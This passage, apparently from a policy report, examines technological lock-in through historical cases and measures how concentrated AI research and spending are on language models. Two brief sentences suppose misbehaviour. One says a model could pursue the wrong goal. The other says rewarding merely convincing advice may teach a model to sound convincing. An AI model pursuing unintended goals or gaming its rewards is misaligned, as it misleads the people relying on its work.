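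Congress then took over much of the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's owner had to buy as much insurance as private companies would sell, and the government covered a further $500 million. The Act capped the public's claims for any one accident at the sum of the two. General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. Using the lowest available estimate, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, value this subsidy at about $14 billion in 2010 dollars up to 2005. The commission's known spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972 was $12.7 billion in the same dollars. Estimates of the subsidy vary because nobody knows how likely a very large accident was, and some are several times higher.

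The liability cap covered every reactor design, but it indirectly favoured light water by encouraging electricity companies to buy reactors early, when light water was the design closest to being ready for sale.

The commission's own demonstration programme did distinguish between designs. Earlier rounds supported plants cooled by sodium, heavy water and organic liquids as well as light water. In the round that opened in August 1962, the commission sought large plants using proven technologies and offered research worth up to 10% of a plant's cost. Holl and colleagues list three projects from that round, all with pressurised light-water reactors. Preferring proven designs makes sense for a buyer who wants reliable electricity, but it favours whichever design has already received the most development.

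Electricity companies then ordered many large nuclear plants with almost no evidence about what such plants cost to build or run. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices. Both lost money on them, but the offers convinced customers that the technology was mature. In the year and a half after the offers ended, electricity companies ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price. Gillespie and colleagues report that customers had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, equivalent to about 70 large reactors, by the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running.

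Establishing that a rejected design would have been better is much harder. Gans, summarising Cowan, writes that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* also says that light water wasn't the obvious choice, and that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. But Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water designs proved the most economical and reliable in the commission's own experimental and demonstration reactors. Continuing safety and technical problems, for example, kept the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit from ever entering commercial operation.

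The commission's comparison was unfair because light water had already had years of naval development. It also produced little evidence on the designs that critics of light water prefer. Only one heavy-water plant in the demonstration programme was finished, and the gas-cooled plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, started up in 1967, four years after the first commercial orders for light water. Experience abroad is mixed. Canada built its nuclear industry on heavy water and still uses it. Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled design, and its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. This history is much stronger evidence for Cowan's claim that military spending gave light water its lead than for the claim that another design would have served the world better.

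The case also doesn't fully fit Arthur's model. In the model, a technology improves with each adoption, but American light-water plants became more expensive. Those completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues could not separate the causes, which probably include new safety rules, larger and more complex designs, and customers who had never built a reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators required safety improvements even in plants under construction, which meant further investment in light water. Construction wasn't getting cheaper, so if the industry was locked in, the reasons were probably its trained staff, suppliers and licensing experience.

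The government did not intend to rely on light-water reactors permanently, because they depend on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. In its 1962 report to President Kennedy, the commission said that only breeder reactors, which produce new fuel as they run, could solve the long-term energy problem. But in 1983 Congress stopped funding the main demonstration breeder, at Clinch River in Tennessee. Lock-in may have contributed to this failure, but so did the discovery that uranium was more plentiful than planners had feared, which removed much of the need for a successor.

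The reactor case is a warning about public spending as much as about markets, because a government department chose the design for submarines and that choice shaped an industry with different needs.

### Leaded petrol and refrigerants

The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped to invent two products that governments later forced off the market. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. In 1928 he and his colleagues developed freon, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Gans notes that in both cases regulation first encouraged the research that made substitutes workable, then made companies adopt them although they were more expensive at the time.

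In these successes, governments knew about the harm, a substitute existed and only a few companies made the product. The history of leaded petrol shows that the first two conditions weren't enough on their own. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning while making the additive. Engineers also knew that blending alcohol into petrol prevented knocking. The United States still used leaded petrol widely for another fifty years.

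Catalytic converters finally ended the deadlock over leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on exhaust gases that carmakers could meet only by fitting converters, which lead ruins. Carmakers had helped to create the market for leaded petrol, but now they needed an alternative. From 1974, the US Environmental Protection Agency required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Researchers then found that lead levels in Americans' blood were falling along with sales of leaded petrol, which made the damage much easier to measure. The agency cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% between 1985 and 1986. A full ban for ordinary cars followed in 1996, by which time owners of older cars had had twenty years to replace them.

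Governments began restricting CFCs before they were certain of the harm. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned them from most aerosol sprays four years later. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, looked for substitutes but cut back this work in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont resumed its research the next year.

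Governments agreed to halve CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, when scientists were still establishing the cause of the ozone hole and the main substitutes for refrigeration weren't yet on sale. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. These substitutes were partly a result of the regulation. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals might work, but they cost more than CFCs, so it had little reason to finish developing them until it expected governments to restrict CFCs.

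The small number of producers helped because governments could monitor them easily and the same companies were well placed to make the replacements. A firm that expects to sell the substitute has less reason to fight a ban. But the fast switch also led to substitutes that were harmful in other ways, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce the hydrofluorocarbons that had replaced many CFCs.

Both switches also left most of the surrounding system in place. Drivers filled up at the same stations, and households kept buying refrigerators, though manufacturers had to redesign some parts. Gans contrasts these switches with the car engine. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, but drivers have begun switching in large numbers only recently. Electric cars need different factories, skills and refuelling equipment.

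In AI, replacing a harmful training dataset or a fine-tuning method would be like taking lead out of petrol, while moving from language models to a different approach would be more like replacing the petrol engine. A few large developers would be easy to monitor, as the CFC makers were, but they might not expect to lead the market for the replacement. The Montreal Protocol's success is therefore better evidence that governments could force changes within an approach than that they could move an industry to a new one.

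### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

AI research has already changed its leading approach once. Nearly all current AI systems are built from neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not perform certain basic tasks. For much of the following decade, funders and leading laboratories preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning.

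Interest in neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network. By the end of the decade, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had built a network that read handwritten postcodes. But other methods of machine learning were easier to train and analyse, and performed as well or better on many of the small data sets of the 1990s, so neural networks became unfashionable again.

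Neural networks overtook rival methods in computer vision within about a year. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. The correct answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards designed for video games.

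Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that graphics cards help to explain both the long delay and the sudden success of neural networks. Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors carry out complicated instructions largely one after another, which suited symbolic AI. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, as do the video games that graphics cards were built for. In 2012, researchers at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics processors.

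Companies developed graphics cards for video games, not neural networks, so the delay might have lasted longer if people had been less interested in games. A few companies built special chips for neural networks earlier, but ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a special chip could be out of date soon after it went on sale. Hooker thinks this has changed because general-purpose processors now improve more slowly. Companies therefore design chips for neural networks, and ideas that need a different kind of calculation fall further behind.

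This history can support opposite conclusions about steering research. Neural networks came back after a period when other methods dominated, and no government had to ban those methods. That suggests research directions are easier to reverse than the choice of a reactor, because a laboratory can change its methods without rebuilding an industry. But neural networks survived partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which relies heavily on public money, funded them when they were unfashionable. From 2004 it supported a small group led by Hinton that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun and Bengio have since become prominent advocates of alternatives to today's leading approach.

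The earlier neglect may not have been a mistake. In 1990, computers were far too slow and data sets too small for the networks that succeeded in 2012, so doubling the number of researchers might have achieved little. The field benefited from keeping a few researchers at work until conditions changed, which is close to the idea of option value. The Canadian group cost very little compared with the size of the industry that grew out of its field.

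The hardware lottery also affects some of today's competing approaches more than others. World models are mostly neural networks too and run on the same chips as language models, so hardware is little obstacle to them. Systems with formal safety guarantees rely partly on mathematical proof, which involves long chains of logical steps that graphics processors speed up much less. Their developers may therefore also have to pay for more suitable machines.

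### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In the usual story, as Arthur tells it, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the metal bars of his typewriter would jam less often. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and nearly all other manufacturers followed. August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932, reportedly 35% faster, never caught on. The economist Paul David made the story widely known in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

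In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found only weak evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY. The strongest support came from a 1944 US Navy experiment that measured the progress of its two groups of typists in different ways. Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, was a naval officer at the time. A 1956 government study found that experienced typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. Further training then helped them no more than further practice on QWERTY helped other typists. Later ergonomic studies found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

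They raised similar doubts about video recorders. The first VHS machines could record for two hours and Sony's rival Betamax for only one, which mattered to people who wanted to record a film. The online explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still lists VHS and QWERTY as inferior technologies that won.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected on theoretical grounds that if a neglected technology is better, its owner can profit by paying people to adopt it. In the numerical example above, an owner of B could win the whole market with discounts worth about 3 in total, provided A's owner didn't respond. Firms can also attract users by renting out equipment, guaranteeing results or offering free training. Lock-in to an inferior technology should therefore be rare.

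In a later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations that people often confuse. In the first, history determines which of several equally good options people adopt, such as driving on the left or the right. In the second, people choose sensibly with the information they have and regret it later. In the third, people could have known at the time that a better choice was available and worth making. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only in the third situation, and they found no convincing examples of it.

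David replied that this standard is too strict. It treats an outcome as efficient whenever nobody could have profitably corrected it at the time, which makes inefficiency almost impossible by definition. He also argued that history matters in economics even when the winning technology isn't inferior. The reply is fair, but QWERTY is still a good example only of a standard that persists, because the evidence that it is inferior is weak.

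The argument about owners is weaker for whole approaches than for products. Dvorak had a patent on his keyboard, but nobody owns the idea of a heavy-water reactor or a world model. A company that spent heavily to establish such an approach would share the benefits with every competitor that later adopted it. Owners of leading products can also offer discounts, as General Electric and Westinghouse did with their fixed-price reactors. Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning also doesn't cover harm to people who don't buy the product. For example, drivers who bought leaded petrol had no reason to pay more for a fuel without lead to protect other people's children.

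Choices that people make sensibly and regret later also matter for policy, even if no market has failed, because an alternative can have option value whether or not anyone made a mistake.

### The paths nobody took

Economists studied reactors, keyboards and leaded petrol because something seemed to have gone wrong, so these cases are not enough to estimate how often industries get stuck with a bad technology. Twenty such cases would be evidence of a serious and common problem if there had been 100 similar contests between technologies, but of a rare one if there had been 10,000. Estimating the risk for AI would require a list of contests drawn up without knowing how they ended.

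A rejected technology stops developing, so even in a well-documented case historians have to compare a mature product with an imagined one. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have turned out better than petrol cars with the same development. He cites a 1970 NASA study which estimated that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. That is an engineer's estimate for a car that nobody built in large numbers, and seventy years of experience might have solved the problems of steam or uncovered new ones.

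Comparing countries that chose different technologies, as Canada and Britain did with reactors, gives some evidence of which technology was better. But the countries also differ in their regulators, builders and electricity markets, so a cheaper or safer plant in one doesn't prove that its design was better. There is even less evidence of this kind for AI, because its leading developers around the world have mostly pursued the same approach.

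## Measurements of how concentrated AI research and investment are

Spending on AI seems to be much more concentrated on language models than published research is. In 2025, about one in five papers at the leading AI conferences had a language-model keyword. Yet OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, almost fifty times what Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised to develop world models.

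### Are the topics of AI research narrowing?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) is the best-known study of how concentrated AI research is, and covers the years before ChatGPT. The team collected 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, often before peer review. They selected those filed under core AI categories up to August 2020, then added papers from other fields that used the same technical terms unusually often. An algorithm grouped words that tend to appear together into topics, such as recommender systems or medical scans.

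They measured the diversity of these topics in three ways. A concentration index adds up the squared shares of all topics, so it equals 1 if every paper is on the same topic. Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines shares and differences. For two topics with shares p and q, it is 2pqd, where d is the distance between them, which is small if the topics often appear in the same papers.

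The table shows these measures for 100 imaginary papers, with language models set at a distance of 0.2 from image recognition and 0.9 from automated proof.

| Papers | Concentration index | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 on language models, 50 on image recognition | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 50 on language models, 50 on automated proof | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 99 on language models, 1 on automated proof | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

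A single paper on automated proof keeps Weitzman's diversity measure high even when almost all researchers work on language models. One paper might be enough to preserve an idea, but not to develop it.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017 on the two measures that use shares. Weitzman's measure mostly rose too, but levelled off before then. Klinger and colleagues also tried a different way of selecting AI papers, a different topic algorithm and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year. In most of these versions, diversity still rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated, and in some it fell.

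The rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, at first made research topics more varied, as people applied it to new problems. But methods could have converged even as topics multiplied, because the same kind of network can be used for different topics, such as reading hospital scans and translating sentences. Topics typical of symbolic AI lost share, which is some sign that this happened.

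More recent data suggest a steady decline in diversity across computer science. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Their measure is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line. They attribute the fall to the field's convergence on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

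The two studies can both be right, because computer science includes much more than AI. Suppose AI grows from 20% to 40% of computer science papers. The chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI then rises from 4% to 16%, so the average pair becomes more alike even if AI research is as varied as before. In 2024, AI accounted for about 41% of computer science publications, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

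Changes in how people write can also look like a narrowing of research. Bekkerman and colleagues found an apparent narrowing in the health and life sciences too, but it largely disappeared when they removed standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions. They made this correction only for those fields, although computer science papers also became more uniform in layout over the decade.

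### How many papers are about language models?

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

Broader definitions give higher shares. *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (PIRA Blog, 2026), a personal blog post on one of the same five conferences, found signs of language models or other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) in 2,260 of 5,410 posters. The poster total is close to the 5,355 accepted papers that ICLR (2026) reports, but the share is rough because the post describes its categories only as overlapping signals. Stanford HAI counts AI publications of every kind, including those in minor journals, and finds a much smaller share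 on generative AI.

| Papers counted | What counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI publications, 2024 | Generative AI label | 13% |
| Five leading conferences, 2023 | "Language model" in a keyword | 8% |
| Five leading conferences, 2025 | "Language model" in a keyword | 19% |
| ICLR posters, 2026 | Any sign of a language or foundation model | 42% |

Research on other subjects grew too. The number of papers at the five conferences without a language-model keyword almost doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025, although their share of the total fell from 96% to 81%. Some of these papers probably use language models without naming them in a keyword. Others are about diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

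World models may be the next research topic to grow suddenly. They were among the topics that showed early signs of a surge in 2025 in an analysis by Khanbayov and Kurban. When Khanbayov and Kurban tested their method on earlier years, 27% of the topics it picked out went on to surge, twice the rate for all topics.

Researchers also change where they publish, which can distort these counts. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that general machine-learning conferences received about 4% of papers by specialists in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) in 2015 and 31% in 2025. The number of language papers at those conferences would have risen even if the same people had continued the same projects.

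A fall in other work's share of papers does not prove that language models displaced that work. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) makes this point about software engineering research. Without records of submissions and rejections, nobody can tell whether AI papers displaced other papers or simply added to them.

### Companies, universities and the people who move between them

Klinger and colleagues also tested whether companies do narrower research than universities. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers with a company author and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendations and the computing systems needed to train large networks. They did relatively little on health, ethics or symbolic methods.

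A comparison of 188 individual organisations, adjusted for how much each one published, gives weaker support. Only 5 of its 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations are at least twice their standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. All five suggest that companies' research is narrower. But some of the most prestigious American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also appeared to have some of the narrowest research, so the divide isn't simply between business and academia.

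Company research may have more influence than its volume suggests. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic and year. This could lead academics toward the methods companies use, though citations can't show whether they would have chosen those methods anyway.

Companies also hire academics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) followed 60,701 AI researchers who had each published over at least five years. About 8% moved from academia to industry. In any given year, academics working on deep learning were about 76% more likely to move than other academics. The gap shrinks to about 19% after adjusting for citations, output and professional connections. Much of it therefore probably reflects companies' preference for highly cited people.

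Researchers' moves from universities to industry could narrow research if they would have tried something different had they stayed. Jurowetzki and colleagues couldn't observe what they would have done, and many of those who left were already working on the leading approach. A comparison with similar academics who stayed showed that the movers' influence, measured by citations, rose at first but declined as they spent longer in industry.

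Stanford HAI reports that 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025 came from companies and only one came from a university working alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of them. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models and selects them partly for state-of-the-art performance, which favours approaches that already perform best.

Companies are far less prominent in published research. They produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68% from universities, and had only 6 of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers, down from 19 in 2022. This may be because companies publish less of what they learn. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Paper counts therefore probably miss a lot of research on language models and make the field look more varied than it is.

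### What researchers think of the leading approach

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, 67% of them from people based mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers. Just over half the respondents were in North America.

The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches, by using more computing power and data, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, according to an online summary by van der Weij. 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

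The answers on reasoning suggest that many respondents wanted to combine approaches. About 77% rated the integration of learning and reasoning methods as very important, and 62% said at least half of human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic techniques. But only about 55% of respondents, roughly 260 people, chose to answer questions on reasoning, and people who work on symbolic methods may have been especially keen to do so.

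The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, went further than the survey, which asked 475 volunteers about scaling current approaches. Someone could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think language models deserve most of the money, or could expect language models to reach AGI and want more work on alternatives for that reason.

Respondents to a survey about the right amount of variety in AI research would have to say how they would divide a fixed budget. Roundtable discussions can explore such questions, but they aren't polls. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a report from the American computing research body CCC, drew on roundtables held in early 2025 but presents only its authors' views.

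### Computing power and money

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But they rent much of it to others, so ownership is weak evidence of which research approaches that computing power supports.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI laboratories at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller language-model developers, social media recommendations, and models for images, biology and robotics. These estimates also include computing power used to answer customers' questions, which isn't research.

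The largest developers' share of the world's AI computing power is growing. Epoch AI gives the illustration that two companies with 20% of the total would have about 80% within five years if they expanded a third faster than the total each year. It notes that growth could slow once chip production can't keep up.

Companies pursuing other approaches have raised large amounts by ordinary standards. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in 2026, and Emulate was in talks to raise up to $700 million. But $1.03 billion would pay for only about a week of the computing power OpenAI planned to buy that year. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year.

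This comparison exaggerates the difference in research effort. Much of OpenAI's computing power serves paying customers, and a young approach may not yet need enormous training runs. Large companies also fund alternatives. Google DeepMind, for instance, develops world models as well as language models, so not all of its budget counts as spending on one approach. Research spending by approach would be the ideal measure, but companies rarely publish it.

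### Whether the alternatives are really different

A company can present itself as an alternative to the leading approach and still rely heavily on it. LeCun's design doesn't learn by predicting the next word, so it might avoid the problem if next-word prediction turned out to be a poor basis for controlling robots.

World models share chips, methods and sometimes ready-made components with language models. Investing in them therefore gives some protection against the weaknesses of next-word prediction, but much less against weaknesses that all large neural networks share. LawZero's predictor, which has some public funding, would probably have those shared weaknesses too. Formal verification is a more independent approach, even if language models write some of the proofs.

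Measured concentration depends on how approaches are grouped. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 70 work on language models, 15 on world models, 10 on other neural networks and 5 on symbolic methods. The largest group has 70% of the researchers, and the concentration index is about 0.53. If all neural networks count as one approach, the largest group has 95% and the index is about 0.91. Both descriptions are accurate, but the broader grouping is better for judging a danger common to all neural networks, and the narrower one for a danger specific to language models.

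### The case that the leading approach deserves its lead

The best argument for concentration is that language models have kept improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

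OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, increased its computing power about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The length of the tasks that models can complete has recently grown faster than that. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that work on the leading approach has stopped producing gains. It isn't conclusive, because a task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily worth ten times as much. Developers also hired more researchers and improved their methods, so computing power wasn't the only input that grew.

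The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that AI experts underestimated progress, and that professional forecasters and the public underestimated it even more. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September. Company leaders, who had the strongest financial reasons to be optimistic, were only slightly too optimistic.

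Published studies of what language models can't do may be out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examines 1,845 publications comparing language models. Half of those published in 2026 tested models at least 531 days old. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon would double almost five times in that period. The AAAI survey has a similar problem, since its respondents answered when the best models' time horizon was still about an hour or less.

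However, progress may be uneven. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to check the answer, such as running tests on a program. Advising a government on housing policy is open-ended because experts can disagree for years about whether the advice was good. The three researchers still expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, so they aren't predicting that the leading approach will stall.

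The gap matters for the choice of approach because reinforcement learning depends on having something to reward. Developers can reward correct proofs millions of times, but rewarding policy advice that merely sounds convincing may teach the model to sound convincing. If the gap keeps widening, approaches that don't depend on such rewards could be especially valuable for open-ended work. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that language models are advancing on both kinds of task, even if at different speeds.

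Language models have improved rapidly partly because they have had most of the money, chips and talent. Nobody knows what world models could do with $50 billion of computing power. But the improvement also attracted investment, most of which came after ChatGPT's success in 2022. A rival approach that has had much less support may be worse, or it may be at the stage language models had reached before the boom.

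Performance tests also don't measure most of the possible harm. A model that can work alone for 27 hours is more useful than one limited to an hour, but it can also do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal. Evidence that the leading approach does more useful work therefore doesn't show that it is better once harm to other people is counted.

### Why a high share isn't proof of a mistake

Even a perfect count of researchers wouldn't show whether too many of them work on language models. As the crowding models showed, the same share can be too high or exactly right, depending on how much one more researcher would add to each approach. Estimating that would require observing what happens when extra people or money reach a lagging approach for reasons unrelated to its promise.

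An approach's share of research can also rise because people have learned that it works well. After neural networks won the image-recognition contest in 2012, a social planner would also have moved researchers toward them. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some variety may be unhelpful, for example if academics keep using older methods because they lack the skills or equipment for newer ones. A field could also be spread evenly over a hundred topics and still neglect the approach that would prove safest.

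The number of researchers working on an approach may matter more than their share of the field for keeping that approach available. One per cent of 100,000 researchers is 1,000 people, but one per cent of 1,000 is only ten, who might struggle to train students or build shared software. Klinger and colleagues suggest estimating the level of activity below which a line of research can't sustain itself. A funder could then compare the cost of keeping each neglected approach above that level with the benefit of having it available later. The funder would still have to judge which approaches might be needed, but wouldn't have to know the ideal share for language models.

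## Statistical studies of redirected research in other industries

Policies have changed what researchers work on in several industries. When fuel became more expensive, carmakers patented more electric and hybrid technology and fewer improvements to engines. Small grants helped new energy companies grow. Biomedical scientists were willing to change topics for money, but required a lot of it to make even a small change. Liability increased research in some cases and reduced it in others. None of the studies covers AI developers.

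### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied 3,412 companies and individuals with car patents. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, to leave out minor ones. This gave them 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

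A fuel tax in one country affects some carmakers more than others, because their sales are spread differently across countries. The team worked out each firm's main markets from where it had filed patents before 1986. If a firm had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices counted for two thirds of the price it faced and German prices for one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The team then examined how firms' patenting changed between 1986 and 2005 as the fuel prices they faced diverged, largely because of national taxes.

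A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Higher fuel prices therefore seem to have drawn research away from engines as well as increasing research on alternatives. The decline was limited to engine patents that did not improve fuel efficiency. Patents on more efficient engines rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. If AI developers were charged for harm, they might likewise respond partly by pursuing other approaches and partly by making language models safer.

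Public concern about the climate could have raised both fuel taxes and clean research, without one causing the other. Aghion and colleagues checked this by looking at electricity prices, which such concern would probably also have raised. Clean patents fell when electricity became more expensive, which is consistent with firms responding to the running costs of each kind of car.

The size of the effect depends on how the statistical method adjusts for lasting differences between firms. The table shows how patents changed for each 1% rise in fuel prices, after allowing for public research spending and emission rules.

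| Method | Years | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The team's preferred method | 1986–2005 | +0.84% | −0.55% |
| Adjusting by each firm's earlier patents | 1986–2005 | +0.67% | −0.62% |
| An older standard method | 1986–2005 | +0.19% (could be chance) | −2.50% |
| The team's preferred method | 1991–2005 | +0.81% | −0.24% (could be chance) |
| Adjusting by each firm's earlier patents | 1991–2005 | −0.01% (could be chance) | −0.51% |

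The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Aghion and colleagues distrust the older method because it assumes that a firm's patents today don't influence the conditions it faces later, which is wrong if firms build on their own earlier work. Even without that method, the effect on clean patents disappears in one version of the analysis, and the effect on dirty patents becomes uncertain in another.

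Firms also tended to keep working on the kind of technology they already knew. A firm with twice as many past dirty patents, with older patents given less weight, filed about 47% more new dirty patents but only 10% more clean ones. A firm with twice as many past clean patents filed about 24% more clean ones but did not file more dirty ones. Firms whose inventors worked in countries with a lot of engine research also filed fewer clean patents.

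These habits make switching slow. In 2005, firms filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, up from about 10 in the 1980s. By the main estimates, a 40% rise in fuel prices would have evened those numbers out at about 83 each. But firms had already accumulated far more knowledge about dirty technology. In the team's simulation, clean knowledge overtakes dirty knowledge after 15 years if fuel prices rise permanently by 40% worldwide, and after more than 25 years if they rise by 10%.

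The same tendency to build on past research reinforces a switch once it has begun. When Aghion and colleagues removed the influence of past patents from the simulation, the 40% price rise had much less effect. This supports the theory that a temporary subsidy combined with a tax can permanently change the direction of research. The team describes the simulation as a rough exploration, and it assumes that patterns from before 2005 continue.

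Public research spending had no detectable effect on clean patents but increased patents on efficient engines. Most of the money was for energy efficiency, so governments seem to have got more of the kind of research they funded.

### Carbon permits, cheap gas and car credits

The European Union's carbon market requires certain power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Its rules apply to individual plants, so they may cover one company but not a similar one. In *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used this difference to estimate that the market increased regulated firms' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10%.

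The firms' other patents also rose, by 0.8%, or 541 patents, according to a summary by the consultancy Swiss Economics. The carbon market thus changed the mix of research by adding low-carbon work without reducing other research, whereas expensive fuel also seems to have reduced work on engines. Adding research would be harder in a field where specialists are scarce, because firms could not easily hire more people.

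Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no effect of the carbon market on patenting by firms outside it. That limits how far the policy could change a whole industry. If regulated firms filed a tenth of all low-carbon patents, for example, a 10% increase in their patents would raise the total by only 1%. The finding also makes the comparison between regulated and unregulated firms more credible, because that comparison would be misleading if the carbon market had changed the unregulated firms' research too.

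Cheaper fossil fuel can have the opposite effect from a carbon price. *Climate Change Directed Innovation and Energy Transition* examines the boom in American shale gas. Gas replaced coal and reduced emissions in the short run, but it also discouraged innovation in clean energy. In the study's model, the shift of research away from renewables raises emissions in the long run, though this result isn't independent evidence for the theory behind the model. Safer language models might weaken demand for rival approaches to AI in the same way.

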